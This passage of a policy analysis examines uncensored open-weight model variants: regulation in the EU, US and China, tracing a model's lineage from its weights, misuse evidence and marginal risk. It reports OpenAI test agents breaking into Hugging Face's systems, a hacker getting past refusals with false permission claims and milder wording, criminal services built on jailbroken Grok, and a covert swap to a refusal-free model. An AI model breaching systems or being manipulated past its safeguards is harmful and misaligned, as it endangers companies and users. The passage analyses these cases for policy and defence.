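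The threshold suits its main purpose of sparing thousands of small companies paperwork when they fine-tune a model for their own business. It misses the removal of refusals because it is based on the computing power used for training, and removing refusals takes almost no training. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, so it could in principle argue that stripping the safeguards from a very capable model changes its systemic risk, however little computing power that takes, but it would then have to pursue people who mostly work under pseudonyms.

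The EU's voluntary AI code of practice asks the original developers of models with systemic risk to use safeguards that withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. This addresses the problem more directly than any American rule does. But no published method reliably makes refusals withstand such attacks, so a developer that followed the code and found a dangerous ability in its model would have to filter the training data or keep the weights private.

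Some important releases may fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The final training run of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of the chips OpenAI used, that comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, although the Commission also counts some other computing, such as generating artificial training data.

Under the Digital Services Act, hosts are generally not liable for illegal content they don't know about, but they must give people a way to report it and act promptly once they know. If they remove something, they must tell the uploader why. An uncensored variant is not illegal in itself, so a report that a model doesn't refuse requests does not oblige the host to act.

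### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

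The total includes later fine-tuning, but the law covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing themselves. Modifying such a model therefore doesn't by itself give someone its developer's duties. Removing refusals on a rented processor takes far less computing than the law's threshold.

The original developer's reporting duty is less clear. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or modification of them, is reportable if it leads to death or injury. But it is hard to call a modification unauthorised when the developer's licence lets anyone change the weights. Catastrophic harm would probably still be reportable under another heading, but by then the variant would have been circulating for some time.

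New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern, with the same revenue threshold and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It adds no duty for modifiers or hosts.

In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities before release. Three anonymous people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) that it would not apply to open-weight models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Outsiders could not check this against the text, which the government had still not published as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

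If the reports are right, the exemption covers open-weight releases, for which testing beforehand matters most because nobody can recall them. A practical reason for the exemption is that many leading open-weight developers are Chinese and might ignore an American scheme, but it would also cover American developers who publish weights.

SUN MEDIA adds that no federal policy obliges developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The American start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals therefore broke no federal safeguard rule, and neither state law applies to it because it did not train the original model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that US companies were commercialising dangerous abilities without any regulation. Such a company would be much easier to regulate than a hobbyist because it has a name, a bank account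 and customers. It also runs the model on computers it controls or rents, so it could add filters and check who its users are.

### China's rules for public services

China has no general AI law. Its main rules on chatbots, the 2023 interim measures for generative AI services, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. These companies are responsible for what their systems produce, and many must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The measures do not cover research and development that involves no public service.

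The duty therefore falls on whoever provides the service, regardless of who made or changed the model. A company that put an uncensored variant into a Chinese app would be responsible for its answers even if someone else had removed the refusals. The company would also struggle to register, because a technical standard issued in 2024 calls for a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of test questions it should decline and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

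China's service rules deal with cheap modification better than a computing threshold does, because they apply to how the finished service behaves. But much of the content they target is political, and they don't govern what happens to weights abroad. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on a US-based platform and a US start-up sold a version with the safeguards removed to customers there, the Chinese rules did not apply to the sale.

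### Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights

Hosts and regulators need to know which model a variant came from, and uploaders don't always disclose it. 10a Labs could not identify the source model for 777 of the 12,360 repositories it studied. Most of those 777 were repackaged copies with invented names and no record of their origin.

Comparing two models' weights often reveals whether one was fine-tuned from the other. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights remain largely unrelated even if they learn the same things. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually ends up close to them.

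An investigator can line up the same layer of two models and calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they match. For two unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero, the typical size of the similarity is about 1/√n. A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, so chance alone would give roughly

1/√16,800,000 ≈ 0.0002.

A lightly modified descendant of a model would have a similarity score close to 1. Compression lowers the score slightly, but the resemblance is still detectable. Merged models are harder to trace because they resemble several parents, and someone who disguises a model's origin can defeat a simple comparison.

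This would help a host enforce its own decisions. At present it can recognise an exact copy of a removed file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Compressing the model again changes the hash but not the model's ancestry. A host could compare each new upload with, say, 200 widely used base models and with the variants it has already removed. It could skip most of those comparisons, because models of different shapes are rarely derived from one another. Checking a whole platform would be a bigger job, but not an unreasonable one. The researcher who found the five infected models scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, though only for hidden programs and tampered settings.

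A variant's ancestry alone does not show that anyone removed its refusals. A model that answers insurance questions may have the same parent as one that writes ransomware. The host would also have to send the variant harmful requests and compare its compliance rate with the parent's. This test takes little computing power for a small model, but it requires data-centre hardware for one the size of GLM-5.3.

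Investigators could use the same evidence to enforce the law. The EU's one-third test, for example, depends on knowing the original model, which they could identify even if the modifier didn't disclose it. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for harm. Tracing can establish the order of some of those steps, but it doesn't identify the people involved, many of whom use pseudonyms. It also requires the weights, which an outside investigator won't have if a company offers a variant only through an API or a criminal runs one on a private server.

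## Who uses uncensored variants and how much harm they add

When people run a model on their own machines, nobody else can see what they ask it, so the evidence about who uses uncensored variants is indirect. It comes from makers' descriptions of the variants, applications that other people build with them, posts on criminal forums and a few interviews. Sexual role play and fiction account for much of the demand. Criminals use these models too, but the attackers in the best-documented recent break-ins involving AI used closed models.

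### Why people want a model that doesn't refuse

Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of their 11,598 uncensored models for words that reveal a purpose. The shares below add up to more than 100 percent because 2,915 models matched more than one purpose.

| Advertised purpose | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Erotic role play | 3,446 | 30% |
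| Other sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Coding without restrictions | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

A manual check of 100 models found the labels 93 percent accurate, but the labels describe what makers advertise. Somebody who wants malware can use a general-purpose variant, and that use would not appear in the row for hacking. Most of the 11,598 models are compressed copies, so a role-play model popular with redistributors is counted many times.

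Much of the demand is a reaction to refusals. Lin and colleagues note that questions about code, medicine and security are especially likely to be refused because they involve sensitive knowledge. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2026 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's requests for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker. In WYSU's story, Noam Schwartz of Alice says that models without guardrails can help with security research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, says in the same story that police may use them to simulate attacks.

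Privacy is another attraction. AISI lists private hosting, which sends no data back to the provider, among the benefits of open-weight models. An unmodified model offers the same privacy, so this is mainly a reason to run a model at home rather than to choose an uncensored one. But a person who asks about an embarrassing illness may want both an answer and no record of the question.

Some people object to the developers' power to set the rules. The man who wrote the automated removal tool told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He compares AI to a search engine, which criminals also use.

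The NPR story also reports that a user on a cybercrime forum wanted to get around a model's refusals to make scam calls, and another user recommended the removal tool. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. That claim doesn't establish which model the person used or whether its answers were correct.

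### When safeguards blocked an investigation

In July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They had to submit large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

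The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware to rebuild a timeline of around 17,600 events. Hugging Face estimates that the AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The logs contained stolen credentials, which never left the company's systems.

GLM-5.2 was the ordinary release, with its refusals in place. The episode is evidence that hosted safeguards can obstruct legitimate work, but a model with less restrictive safeguards solved the problem without anyone having to remove them. A hosted provider could offer something similar by giving vetted investigators looser filters. That would have helped Hugging Face only if it had registered beforehand, and the company would still have had to send its credentials to an outside provider.

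### Uncensored models in criminal services

Lin and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence of criminal use. They gathered 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and narrowed these to 188 that appeared to generate uncensored text. They were able to identify the models behind 65 applications by examining settings pages, online discussions and network traffic. Of these 65, 52 used at least one uncensored model.

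Of those 52 applications, 37 offered erotic role play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking help or malicious code, and 8 adult storytelling; some offered several. Lin and colleagues class everything except the chat as malicious, which covers 43 of the applications. Their definition is much broader than crime, because erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries.

Users of one role-play service could reportedly find prompts there associated with child sexual abuse. The operator banned such prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users got around the ban. Lin and colleagues traced the service to two uncensored models, which the operator had renamed to hide their origin. Subscriptions cost from $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and users of 183 accounts said in online discussions that they had paid. This is stronger evidence of harm involving uncensored models than anything the study found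 about hacking.

The researchers also searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models. From 16,106 listings, they identified 32 about these models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for a paid criminal service.

A search by name misses sellers who rename their models, as the role-play service did. It also can't show how many people bought a product or whether anyone was harmed. The data end in July 2025, before the automated removal tool and the most capable open-weight models of 2026 appeared.

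The study defines "uncensored" broadly enough to include early base models that had no refusals to remove. Sellers on the forums claimed that two of the services ran on one such model, GPT-J-6B, so even perfect safeguards on later models would not have stopped them.

### Which recent cases involved a variant

Several criminal services advertised as "uncensored" have appeared in 2026. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found one for sale by subscription and that it could generate malware. The seller offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.

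The label "uncensored" is poor evidence of what a customer gets. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes a chatbot that its operator marketed to criminals as having no filters or guardrails. Researchers at ThreatDown examined its code and traced its main abilities to Grok, a model hosted by xAI, which means the operator was renting access from the industry it claimed to bypass. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* (2025) describes a similar product that apparently consisted of Grok with standing instructions to ignore its safeguards.

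Security companies profit from alarm about such services, so their doubts deserve attention. Rapid7 thinks the demand is real but finds that many of the services are short-lived or deceptive. Sophos published a selection of AI crime tools from forums but had not validated the sellers' claims. ReliaQuest concludes from forum posts that most criminals prefer existing models to building their own, and that they manipulate or jailbreak mainstream models or switch to uncensored open-weight ones.

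An uncensored variant did play a clear part in an incident that November. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, reports that an intruder replaced a model that the company Prime Intellect was serving to customers. The replacement refused almost nothing, but Prime Intellect's tests of two general abilities found no difference between the models, so a customer who checked only answer quality would have noticed nothing. The swap exposed people to an unsafeguarded model without their knowledge, which is a different danger from users seeking one out.

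The better-documented attacks involved closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) summarises OALABS research on a man who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He showed little skill, and his prompts were often vague. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got those through as well by wording them more mildly.

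The following incidents can all come up in arguments about uncensored variants, but none of them involved harm from those variants. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used Claude in an operation that the company detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm that include fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI.

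This record is biased toward monitored models. Anthropic could write its reports because it can monitor Claude, but nobody monitors a model on a private machine. OALABS learned about the 14 companies because it received a copy of the hacker's working files. A more careful attacker with an uncensored variant might leave no sign of which model he had used. The shortage of traced cases is therefore evidence against widespread visible harm, but only weak evidence that hidden use is rare.

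### What a variant adds to other tools

Even a perfect list of crimes committed with uncensored variants would not measure the harm they add. The marginal-risk test asks how much worse things are than they would be if the variants did not exist:

added harm = harm with variants available − harm without them.

In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a fraud. Without uncensored variants, they use other tools and 100 succeed. With variants, 110 succeed, and all of them use one. Investigators could trace all 110 frauds to variants, but the variants added only 10. In real cases, no one can observe how many frauds would have succeeded without variants, so researchers have to compare a variant with whatever its user would have turned to instead.

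Web search already supplies many dangerous facts, so an uncensored variant adds most when the user also needs help planning a series of steps or writing code. A weak variant may be worse than a search engine because some of its answers are made up. Unlike a list of search results, a chatbot can also encourage people. Hunter told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan to build a bomb with cheerful praise, and he worries about the effect on somebody with no other social contact.

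A jailbroken hosted model is often more capable than an uncensored variant. A variant would have saved the man who broke into 14 companies only from rewording a few requests, but he lacked secrecy. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that fear of having their methods and targets logged had discouraged attackers from using the best models. With GLM-5.2 they could run a capable agent privately, and Saxe expected a black market in access to such models. Two months later, ThreatDown found that a criminal service was still renting Grok, which suggests that some sellers don't mind being watched or find private hosting too much trouble.

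Secrecy comes from having the weights, though, so the original model provides it too. The effect of removing refusals is clearer when uncensored variants are compared with open-weight models that rarely refuse in the first place.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3. The researchers targeted the patch gap, the time between a security fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers, when attackers can learn from the fix where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and experiments. Attempts on Google Chrome failed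 after similar spending.

Ament and colleagues described the task to the model as a security exercise, and it never refused, whether they used Z.ai's own service or another provider. An uncensored variant would have added nothing for this kind of hacking. Similarly, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

Removing safeguards makes a larger difference when the request is openly harmful. Lin and colleagues used 55 harmful prompts to compare samples of uncensored variants with the models they were made from. Abliterated models answered 68 percent of the prompts, and their originals answered 13 percent. For models fine-tuned on uncensored data, the figures were 78 and 21 percent. The researchers counted any reply without a known refusal phrase as an answer, so some answers may have been useless.

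A variant therefore probably helps most when someone has a purpose that is hard to disguise, is bad at finding the right wording, and wants to leave no record. That description fits a lone extremist or a person seeking abusive sexual material better than it fits a professional hacker, who can pass off most requests as ordinary security work. The huge number of variants is also weak evidence of how much harm they add, since the people who gain most may be a small minority of users.

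### How far open models trail closed ones

The comparison with hosted models depends on how capable the open ones are. In July 2026, AISI measured how well open models can hack. It gave them 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also had them attack simulated computer networks. One network requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

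On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The simulations also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the result was not a prediction of how soon open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

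Barry later found a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, using an index that combines hacking benchmarks. AISI used different tasks and models, so Barry's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened. On Anthropic's exploit test, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview less than five months after that model's announcement.

Price matters as well as ability. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help a good deal if the model can do the task but rarely succeeds, though not if it lacks a necessary skill.

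The gap gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to look for flaws in their own software before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If a software company takes the usual 90 days to fix a flaw, a four-month lead leaves users about 30 days to install the fix, and a seven-month lead leaves them about 120.

The patch gap makes the last step more urgent, because each published fix also helps attackers. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers deliver fixes faster and keep them private until they can be delivered. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3's quickest success took 12 hours.

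### Whether serious attacks followed GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agreed that the model had reached the level of Mythos Preview but doubted that this had done much damage. In April, the newsletter's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had conceded that cyberattacks were a more tangible danger than the biological risks people feared from GPT-4.

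In early October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of change. He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing trouble rather than created a new order of risk. He thought his opponents' prediction of severe harm was testable and probably wrong.

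A wave of critical flaws then came to light in widely used software, and people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was no cybersecurity expert. He regretted the word "fine", which he thought understated an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. He cited the Firefox experiment as an example of how much else an attacker needs, such as a way to get victims to visit the malicious page.

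October's events don't settle the argument. Both defenders and attackers disclose flaws, so a surge in disclosures may mean AI is helping people repair software. Lambert took a report of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. A successful attack may also stay hidden for months, so a quiet September was not strong evidence that GLM-5.3 was harmless.

Fasano and colleagues are also writing about what attackers could do, while Lambert is writing about what they have done, so both can be right if attackers are slow to adopt new tools. GLM-5.3 rarely refuses well-disguised hacking requests, so even a major attack traced to it would not by itself show that removing refusals had caused harm.

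### Wide access as a defence

Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 seriously helps attackers but opposes restricting either open or closed models. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He thinks skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so they gain less from AI than defenders do. He adds that AI has been able to help with fraud and deception for several years without revolutionising crime.

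This argument is strongest for organisations with staff who can use the tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Better defensive tools won't soon protect a hospital that has nobody to run them.

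A second argument for access is about power. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that efforts to keep AI from malicious people concentrate control in a few Silicon Valley companies and distract from strengthening computer systems. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) fear that new American rules could ban open models, deliberately or by accident.

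Open weights already weaken that concentration, since anyone with the hardware can run and adapt the model, but refusal training still lets the developer choose what the model will discuss. The removal tool's author objects to that too, and told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent. His concern is most persuasive for political censorship, where a government may have decided what the public can read, and less so for instructions that could help one person kill many others, because giving more people that ability doesn't protect anyone from it.

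### Harm that comes late

Even if uncensored variants have added little harm so far, they could add more later. Attackers need time to learn new tools, and a model that is awkward to use today may become more useful with better software around it. AISI calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model persistent and irreversible.

A developer who wrongly holds back a harmless model can still publish it later, but one who releases a dangerous model can't recall it. Waiting has drawbacks too, since small security teams go without a tool they could have used and a few companies keep control for longer. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to demand better evidence before a release, but it doesn't show on its own that every release should wait.

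How long the danger lasts also depends on the type of harm. A model that can attack the software of 2026 should become somewhat less dangerous as people fix the flaws it can find, though machines that aren't updated will remain exposed. Protection against a new disease takes much longer to develop and distribute than a browser update. A variant that could give a novice real help with biological weapons might therefore remain dangerous for many years, even if nobody misused it in the first few months.
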